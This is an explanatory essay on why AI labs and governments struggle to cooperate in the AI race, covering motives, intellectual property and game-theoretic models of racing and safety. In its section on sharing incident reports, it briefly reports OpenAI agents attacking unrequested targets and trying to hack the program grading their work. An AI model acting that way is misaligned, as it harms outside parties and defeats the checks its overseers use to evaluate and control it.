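# Why cooperation among AI race participants is hard to sustain: divergent motives, credit disputes and intellectual property theft

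## What is the AI race, and what would its participants cooperate on?

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to reach some level of artificial intelligence before their rivals do. For some, the goal is the best-selling product of the year. For others, it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work humans do, or an AI that can design its own successors. The participants have reasons to cooperate on safety, since a disaster at one careless firm would hurt them all and each could save effort by pooling safety research. Yet they often fail to reach agreements to work together, and some of the agreements they do reach don't last.

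Participants in the AI race cooperate when they follow a course that benefits them all if everyone follows it, and they defect when they leave that course for private gain. According to OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), developers cooperate "not by ceasing to compete but by taking appropriate safety precautions".

### The participants in late 2026

The front of the AI race is largely a contest among three American firms: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, lists xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as the other notable American model makers. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 with a model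 trained entirely on Chinese chips. The Chinese firms compete with one another as fiercely as with the Americans. An agreement among three firms would cover most of the American frontier, while a Chinese agreement might need a dozen or more firms and could still leave out later entrants.

How far behind the Chinese labs are depends on the measure. Many of them publish open weights, so anyone can download the trained model and run it (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Customers can use Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models only through an online interface. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took open-weight models' scores on a general index of ability and looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first done as well. On 3 December 2026, the open-weight leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight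 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider for hacking skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on that measure, six to seven months behind. Raschka warns that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the American lead could be longer than his figures suggest.

The length of that lead limits how much American firms could slow down before Chinese labs pass them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead is far shorter than that, he concludes that any arrangement would probably have to include China.

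The US and Chinese governments are also participants in the AI race. They can fund, regulate or shield their own firms, and only they can sign a treaty.

### What being first is worth

For a company, the obvious prize is money. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was advertising a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. The term means all the revenue a product could earn if it won every possible customer, so the figure is closer to a ceiling than a forecast. Being ahead also helps a firm raise capital and hire researchers, and if AI takes over much of AI research, an early lead could widen.

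Concern about safety gives a firm another reason to want to lead the AI race, so it may not slow the race down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that good practices spread when rivals copy a successful firm, and that this works better if the firm is the leader. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. A company could therefore race because it cares about safety and still look, to outsiders, much like one racing for profit.

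States compete in AI to gain power. Chatham House, the London think tank, describes the goal of the contest between the US and China as AGI or "superintelligence" that would give the winner a national advantage no rival could match. Investment is correspondingly large. Private AI investment in the US reached a reported $110 billion, and China's AI investment was on course for $98 billion in 2025, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. A government that believes AI could bring such an advantage also has to fear its rival getting there first, and that fear may be a stronger reason to keep racing than the hope of winning.

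### What they could do together

The most ambitious form of cooperation is pacing, which means slowing the advance of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says this does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align their models (get them to do what people intend) and build safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He proposes three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each firm, common standards and speed limits among firms in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the other two require other companies or governments to take part.

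A less demanding form of cooperation is sharing safety findings and incident reports. Amodei discusses an episode in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Similar but milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. A lab that learns exactly how such an incident happened can check its own systems for the same fault, though the lab that reports it suffers some embarrassment and perhaps gives away a few secrets. Some sharing has already started. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs said the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks.

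Joint research goes further, because the partners produce the findings together. OpenAI's 2019 proposals included shared work on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a system can and cannot do, and on defences against fake images and audio. Rivals could also share data, such as test questions, records of attempted misuse, or the results of safety evaluations. The American nuclear industry set a precedent after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island by creating INPO, a private body that inspects plants and circulates the results within the industry.

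Finally, participants could agree on release dates. They might promise to hold back a model until testers have finished, or to publish a joint result on the same day so that nobody takes the credit early. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body to test the most advanced models across the industry, and the White House has planned to vet such models before wide release. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described both plans in August, when there was still no formal agreement to pause or slow down.

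On September 12, over nine hours, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of AI development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Later that month, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices. During Xi Jinping's state visit, the US and China also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Within a week, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down broader cooperation. The two governments could presumably agree on the incident channel because it doesn't commit either of them to slowing development.

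### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps to explain why goodwill may not be enough for cooperation. For example, two firms, A and B, might each have a new model nearly ready. A firm cooperates if it spends three months testing its model, and defects if it releases the model now. Each firm chooses without knowing what the other will do.

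A firm's payoff is T if it defects while the other cooperates, R if both cooperate, P if both defect, and S if it cooperates while the other defects. Each payoff measures how much the firm values that outcome, counting everything it cares about, including the danger. Suppose first that T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
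| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners whom the police tempt to testify against each other.

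Trusting B doesn't give A a reason to cooperate. If B cooperates with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* from defecting. The difference is 1 + *p*, so the more A trusts B to cooperate, the more A gains by defecting.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Joint defection is an equilibrium in this game because a firm's payoff drops from 1 to 0 if it alone switches to cooperation. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either firm raises its payoff from 3 to 5 if it alone defects.

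Now suppose both firms fear an accident more, so each would rather tie when both are careful than win by being reckless. Let R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A should cooperate, since 4 beats 3. If B defects, A should defect, since 2 beats 0. Joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria, so what the firms do depends on what they expect of each other. If B cooperates with probability *p*, A expects 4*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from defecting. Cooperation does at least as well when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A firm that thinks its rival is 60% likely to cooperate should therefore defect, even though both firms would do better if they both cooperated.

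This second game is called the stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only as a group but can each catch a hare alone. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If S rises from 0 to 1, so that cooperating when the other side doesn't is less harmful, a probability of 1/2 is enough.

Either game can produce a collective action problem, which the textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems* defines as a situation in which rational, self-interested agents together bring about an outcome that none of them wants. The payoffs alone lead to this outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the stag hunt the firms must also mistrust each other. Firms in a stag hunt therefore mostly need reassurance, whereas those in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty or future dealings in which a betrayed partner can retaliate.

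Much of the evidence people cite doesn't settle whether the AI race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. That would be true in both games, since a player who cooperates alone gets 0 in each table. The games differ in how a firm behaves when it is *sure* that its rivals will slow down. OpenAI's 2019 page says that companies are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that competitors will do the same, which fits a stag hunt but not a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The public endorsements of September 2026 are weaker evidence than they look, because a firm in a stag hunt would sincerely endorse a general slowdown, but a firm in a prisoner's dilemma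 could also endorse one in the hope that the others would slow down while it carried on.

### What a lab owns

Cooperating on safety often means showing a rival something valuable. The most valuable thing is usually the model weights, the billions or more of learned numbers that make up a trained model and are enough to run it. Copying them takes no longer than copying any other large file, even if training them was very expensive.

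Several kinds of law protect parts of an AI system, each with its own gaps. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights over an invention, usually for twenty years from filing, in exchange for publishing how it works. It applies even to someone who later has the same idea independently. A lab may be able to patent a particular training technique or chip design, but not abstract mathematics, and competitors can learn what to try from the published patent.

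Copyright protects how someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. It covers a lab's source code and documentation. Whether it covers model weights is unsettled, because an automated process produced them and no human chose their values.

Trade secret law suits AI firms better. It protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, for as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights, training recipes and records of failed experiments can all qualify. The law doesn't protect against a rival who makes the same discovery independently or learns the secret by studying a product obtained honestly, which is called reverse engineering. Protection ends once the secret becomes public.

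An AI company's terms of service are a contract with its users. They can restrict what users do with a model's outputs, including training another model on them, which is called distillation. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and the company may struggle to find out who broke it, or to sue them if they live abroad.

Reliance on secrecy is itself an obstacle to cooperation. Chatham House observes that private companies treat even safety test results as proprietary, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights. The US sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could choose to regulate at home. If nobody can check whether the others are keeping an agreement, each participant has to guess the value of *p* in the tables.

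### Early warnings

Before the present race began, a 2017 conference of AI researchers at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles. One called on teams developing AI to cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards, but there was no means of enforcing it.

In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) divided the possible racers into states, corporations and rogue actors, and predicted that the advantage of reaching AGI first would lead some companies to compromise on safety. They preferred a treaty and a single worldwide AGI project under the United Nations, modelled on the International Space Station. They also proposed a global watchdog that could freeze dangerous programmes, but thought it less likely to happen because it is easier to get people to build something together than to set up a group that forbids things to everyone else. At the time, they regarded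 AGI as speculative fiction, perhaps decades away. Eight years later, their diagnosis of corporate incentives has held up better than their remedies, since the two leading powers have agreed only to talk and to set up a channel for incidents.

Participants in the AI race have cooperated only modestly, for reasons more specific than "competition." They may want different things, in which case no single agreement suits them all. A firm may benefit from racing even if it fears the outcome, and it may not notice that a rival has broken an agreement until it is too late to respond. Partners argue over credit and plagiarism, or one of them publishes before the agreed date. Competitors copy models and reverse-engineer products, and employees leave with trade secrets. To prove it has kept an agreement, a firm may have to reveal the information it is trying to protect.

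## Do the participants want the same thing?

The payoffs in a game stand for what each player values, so two firms facing the same choice may be playing different games. In 2018 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, gathered people from AI labs and policy groups to discuss how the great powers might coordinate on AGI. In the resulting white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues wrote that people may want to build AGI for long-term profit, for intellectual progress or to do good in the world, and that each motive calls for a different incentive to coordinate. They gave the idea only a few lines, as a suggestion for further research, and recommended fully mapping the participants' motives. They also doubted that ordinary economic incentives could compete with the advantages AGI might bring.

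A rough version of that map looks like this. The last column is a guess at what might persuade a participant with each motive.

| Motive | What cooperation could cost | What might win the participant over |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Sales lost to rivals | Limits or fines that apply to every seller |
| Scientific priority | Credit for a discovery | Recorded dates, joint publication |
| A mission to make AI safe | Influence over how AI develops | Evidence that rivals are careful too |
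| Distrust of a particular rival | Protection from that rival | Checks on the rival's power |
| National security | A military advantage | Limits that each side can verify |
| Prestige | A famous first | A visible part in a joint success |
| Technological self-reliance | Independence from foreign suppliers | Supplies that no foreign government can cut off |

An offer that satisfies one participant can be worthless to another with a different motive. Equal limits on sales, for example, do not reassure a government that fears a rival's secret military programme.

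### What the companies want

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its shares to a fund for the public good, and its founders say they will give away 80% of what they own. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained in the article that the directors of an ordinary company may have to accept a very high bid even from a buyer they think will harm the public, while those of a public benefit corporation can take the harm into account. But Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society, so the legal form allows a company to put its mission first while doing little to require it.

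Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering gives a more commercial picture. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On pacing, the company commits only to the outside evaluators that Amodei had already promised. Anthropic also warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

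A prospectus is hard to interpret as evidence of motive, because companies list remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits but also want to sound like a normal business. Still, a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors about its plans, so the passage on self-improvement probably deserves more weight than a mission statement. Investors were not deterred, and Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

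OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to put its mission ahead of winning. It committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Duettmann and colleagues praised the charter as a signal of cooperation. A firm that cared only about good outcomes could sincerely make this promise. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival counted as value-aligned, and a firm that distrusts its rivals will rarely decide that one does.

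Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed some of the founders' private motives. Musk helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, alleging that Sam Altman and others had abandoned the mission for profit. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself backed a for-profit company in 2017, under his own control, and that he was now trying to hold back a competitor to his own lab, xAI (which has separately sued OpenAI over trade secrets). In a 2017 email from the court record, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they all worried about Demis Hassabis of DeepMind creating an AGI dictatorship. He said that, for the same reason, it was a bad idea to set up OpenAI so that Musk could become a dictator if he chose. The jury that decided the case in May 2026 ruled on legal claims, not on which motive was the real one. The emails suggest that the founders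 had several motives at once. They agreed about the mission, and even about which rival to fear, but couldn't agree on who should be in charge.

Prestige and scientific curiosity are harder to separate from the other motives. Duettmann and colleagues noted that DeepMind and OpenAI spent heavily on feats that fascinated the public, such as mastering the board game Go and the video game Dota 2. A famous result satisfies a scientist's wish to be first and also attracts investors and recruits.

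### What the governments want

American officials mostly describe their aim as winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's stated goal of "global AI dominance". In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-scale programme to acquire AGI. But the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and, under certain conditions, lets Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China. A government that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to allow that, so commercial interests presumably matter too.

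China also officially aims to lead in AI, with a 2017 State Council plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But Chinese leaders put much of their emphasis on self-reliance and on using AI throughout the economy, as Xi Jinping did in a speech to the Politburo in April 2025. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race was constructed and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the US. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in competitive policies.

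This evidence covers only what China does in public, so it would not include a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if it believes the US is racing. If the US races because it fears a Chinese programme, it could therefore help prompt China to start one.

The difference in aims affects what a treaty could offer. If China mainly wants self-reliance, it might accept slower progress towards superintelligence but refuse an agreement that left it permanently dependent on American chips. An American offer to share the benefits of a US-led project could fail for the same reason.

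Participants can agree on the wording of an agreement but still disagree about its purpose. Duettmann and colleagues observed that an American might define "good" AI by human rights, which China understands differently, and that some in China might see "safety" as an obstacle to efficiency. They also warned against treating China as a single actor, since many agencies and companies there have their own agendas.

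### How motives change the game

A firm that defects while its rival cooperates gains the value of winning but also faces a greater risk of an accident. If winning matters more to the firm, its payoff from defecting alone (T) is greater than its payoff from mutual cooperation (R), and it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the added risk matters more, R is greater than T, and the firm is in a stag hunt, provided it would still rather defect than cooperate alone.

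Suppose firm A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), while firm B has those of the stag hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0). As before, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 2 |

A does better by defecting, whatever B does. B would cooperate if it thought A was at least two-thirds likely to cooperate, but if B understands A's payoffs, it knows that A will defect, so it defects too. Joint defection is the only equilibrium, and the firms get payoffs of 1 and 2 when they could have had 3 and 4.

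Suppose inspectors can assure each firm that the other is testing its model. That is enough for B to cooperate. But A gains most from defecting when B is holding back, so A needs a penalty instead. If A loses 3 whenever it defects, defecting against a cooperative B leaves it with 2, less than the 3 it gets by cooperating. Defecting against a B that also defects leaves it with −2, less than the 0 it gets by cooperating. A therefore cooperates in either case, and B, if it knows about the penalty, cooperates without facing one of its own. An agreement that offered both firms only reassurance would fail even though one of them sincerely wanted it.

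Distrust of a particular rival also makes cooperation in a stag hunt harder. Suppose B thinks it would be terrible for A in particular to win, so B's payoff from cooperating alone falls from 0 to −4. If A cooperates with probability *p*, B's expected payoff is 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 4 from cooperating and still 2 + *p* from defecting. B now needs *p* to be at least 6/7, or about 86%, to cooperate, up from 67%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call this hostility "enmity" in their model of an AI race. It fits the 2017 emails, whose writers feared losing to Hassabis more than losing in general.

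These payoffs are invented, and no real company has a single set of them. A company's founders, employees and shareholders may want different things, so its motives also depend on who controls it. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the founders hold a special share that will let them largely run the company indefinitely, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust meant to protect its mission.

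### When firms agree on the goal but not on the danger

Two firms that want exactly the same thing can also make opposite choices. Suppose that pacing gives a firm a sure payoff of 4. Racing gives it an even chance of winning 10 or getting nothing, which is worth 5 on average. But racing also causes a disaster with probability *q*, and a disaster leaves nothing for anyone. The expected payoff from racing is therefore 5(1 − *q*), which exceeds 4 if *q* is below 20%.

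A firm that puts the probability of disaster at 10% expects a payoff of 4.5 from racing, which is more than the sure 4 from pacing, so it races. A firm that puts the probability at 30% expects only 3.5 from racing, so it prefers to pace. The two firms value the outcomes the same way and differ only in their estimates of the risk. But the second firm can't secure the 4 by pacing alone, because the first firm's racing endangers both.

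More generally, if the prize is *W* and the sure payoff is *s*, racing is the better choice when *q* is below 1 − 2*s*/*W*. Doubling the prize to 20 raises the threshold from 20% to 60%, so the firm that believes in a 30% chance of disaster would then race as well. Outsiders who see a firm racing therefore can't tell whether it values winning highly or thinks disaster is unlikely. The difference matters to anyone trying to bring about cooperation, because better evidence about the danger could change an optimistic firm's mind but might not sway one that wants the prize badly enough.

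Experts disagree widely about the danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, while most put the chance lower. Motives also affect these beliefs. A person who stands to make a fortune from racing has a reason to find a low estimate of the danger convincing, and may do so sincerely. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" really think they are working for the good of humanity.

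Disagreement of this kind makes racing more likely even if everyone means well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, and each judges the action with some error, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. In one of their examples, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

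The curse gets worse as the number of participants grows. Suppose the true value of *q* is 30%, so nobody in the example above should race, but each firm has a 16% chance of wrongly putting it below 20%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one firm races is 1 − 0.84³, or about 41%, with three firms, and 88% with twelve. Real firms read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance will rise less steeply as firms are added. A firm also has to be near the front of the race for its misjudgement to matter much. But a larger field is still more likely to include an outlier. According to Rendall and colleagues, a 2020 study found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety.

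Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's remedy is for each member to give weight to the others' restraint. A firm that alone thinks it safe to race should suspect that it is wrong. This is good advice for firms that share a goal and respect one another's judgement, but it is unlikely to persuade a firm that thinks its competitors are exaggerating the danger in order to slow it down.

### Races in simulation

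Researchers can watch people play the AI race as a game, which, unlike the real race, can be run several times to see who defects. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of a technology tree. Each team commits to its choices without knowing the others' and can keep some actions secret. A human facilitator then works out the results. The race ends in AI powerful enough to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a roll of the dice helps determine whether it is safe.

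*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 AI race simulation games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When all research was public, the companies almost always started to race. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often gave it a low priority themselves. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team deploying the final system a chance to delay, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

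In a few games, the players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with significant research capacity defected. In quite a few games, the runner-up in a race launched an attack to stop the leader from finishing. The best results came when players recognised the problem early and spent years of game time building trust before signing a treaty with strict verification.

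Most players knew the arguments about AI risk, and many worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Despite their concern about safety, they raced and refused to delay once they had a company to run. But the rules gave each team victory conditions, and nobody dies if a simulated AI goes wrong. The games are therefore better evidence of how people act when given a motive to win than of which motives real executives have.

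The study has other weaknesses, most of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The findings come from the experience of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games. They recruited players by word of mouth, largely from groups already interested in AI risk, and held about half of the games in Britain. Players portraying China tended to take safety seriously, but most players were Europeans or Americans, so this is weak evidence of Beijing's attitude. The designers also built in the assumptions that AI progresses rapidly and that companies get ahead of their governments unless the governments act early. The frequency of defection in the games therefore can't serve as an estimate for the real world.

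### Is a careful leader better than a careless one?

A safety-minded company that joins the race is the hardest participant to classify by motive. Its defenders believe that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a national version of this argument. He wrote that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of it when necessary and spend the time on safety.

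Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan requires several things to go right. China would have to do nothing while the United States approached a decisive advantage. The United States would then have to use its lead to work on safety, although the present administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. An American monopoly could also give an American dictator too much power.

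*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique by CA23 (2026), attributes a similar plan to Anthropic, which is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on safety research. CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed but offers a case for it, arguing that hardly anyone else has a complete plan, that commercial success brings influence over policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

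On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, led a public attack on this reasoning. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI before anyone else, although the company itself warns that such AI might escape human control or put too much power in a few hands. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety called the company's attempt to build such systems reckless. More than a thousand people had signed the statement by 24 November.

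The signatories don't share the same aim either. They include founders of campaigns to pause AI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to advance faster, and a co-founder of xAI. They can agree that Anthropic's branding is misleading without agreeing on whether it should slow down. The statement also doesn't show that a less careful firm would do better in Anthropic's place. The statement's strongest point is that good intentions don't make a race safe, because a firm that races out of concern for safety puts the same pressure on its rivals as one that races for money.

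Nate Soares, who signed the statement and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a narrower criticism in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he holds that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, a safety-minded firm's efforts to end the race matter more than how carefully it races. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifice, but thinks a firm can be better than the alternatives and still not be good enough.

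The two readings of Anthropic predict much the same behaviour while it is trying to get ahead. Their predictions differ only when it has a lead and must choose between using it up on safety and extending it. According to CA23, that choice probably won't matter much, because Anthropic seems likely to lead by less than a month.

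## Why can racing pay even for those who fear the result?

A government can believe that a superintelligent AI might escape control and kill everyone, and still conclude that it should build one. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman give an example in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if the US holds back. The US would consider that as disastrous as losing control of its own system, whether China lost control or gained a decisive military advantage. Since 10% is less than 20%, the US goes ahead.

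Someone can reason this way without being greedy or careless. But the 20% is a forecast of what China will do, and China may be making a similar forecast about the US. If each were sure that the other would hold back, neither would have a reason to take the 10% risk. Several groups of researchers have built models to work out how sure they need to be, which depends on the payoffs. In the simplest models, each participant decides only once.

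### What makes cooperation worthwhile

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, named five factors that make an AI company more likely to cooperate on safety. All five come from comparing expected payoffs. If a firm thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

*p*R + (1 − *p*)S ≥ *p*T + (1 − *p*)P

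Each factor changes one of the five quantities.

| Factor | Change that helps | What might bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Firms are open about their plans and actions |
| Shared upside | R rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | S rises | Firms are less hostile, so losing hurts less |
| Low advantage | T falls | Courts and regulators penalise unsafe products |
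| Shared downside | P falls | Customers pay less for unsafe products |

The condition is easier to use in the form *p*(R − T) ≥ (1 − *p*)(P − S). The left side is what a firm gains by cooperating if its rival also cooperates, and the right side is what it loses by cooperating if the rival defects, each weighted by the probability of that case. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is greater than R, so the left side is never positive and the firm does better by defecting, however likely its rival is to cooperate. In a stag hunt, the firm should cooperate if *p* is at least (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)), which gives the two-thirds found earlier.

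Trust is the least dependable of the five factors. Askell and colleagues expect more trust to help except in games where each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. But it can also backfire in a prisoner's dilemma, as in the earlier example. More trust strengthens the case for cooperating only if R + P is greater than T + S. Firms that build trust before they change the payoffs could therefore make defection more tempting.

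Drug companies also gain from getting to market quickly, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already penalize them for their failures. AI companies face weaker pressure because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on other people, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

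Their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first. In many markets, later entrants do better because they learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. If that were true of AI, T would be lower and racing less attractive.

### How much safety a leader gives up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

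A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that fears disaster much more than defeat therefore has a low *e*, even if it dislikes its rivals.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only with a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, since that is the chance that its AI will work. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, or *s*(1 − *e*) on average. It therefore undercuts the leader if

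*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/*e*. It has no reason to go lower, so it chooses exactly Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. Halving enmity to 0.4 or doubling the lead to 0.4 would each raise safety to 0.5.

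Both teams suffer from this. At enmity 0.8, the leader can expect 0.25 and the runner-up 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the leader could choose *s* = 1 without risking a loss, the teams could expect 1 and 0.2, four times as much each. But the runner-up could then win with a safety level just under 0.8 and expect nearly 0.8 instead of 0.2, so the leader would have little reason to trust a promise not to do so. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the low safety level gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other's last cut.

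The model also gives the overall risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters relative to skimping on safety. In the simplest case, none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only adds danger, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so more teams or more enmity means less safety.

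With μ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

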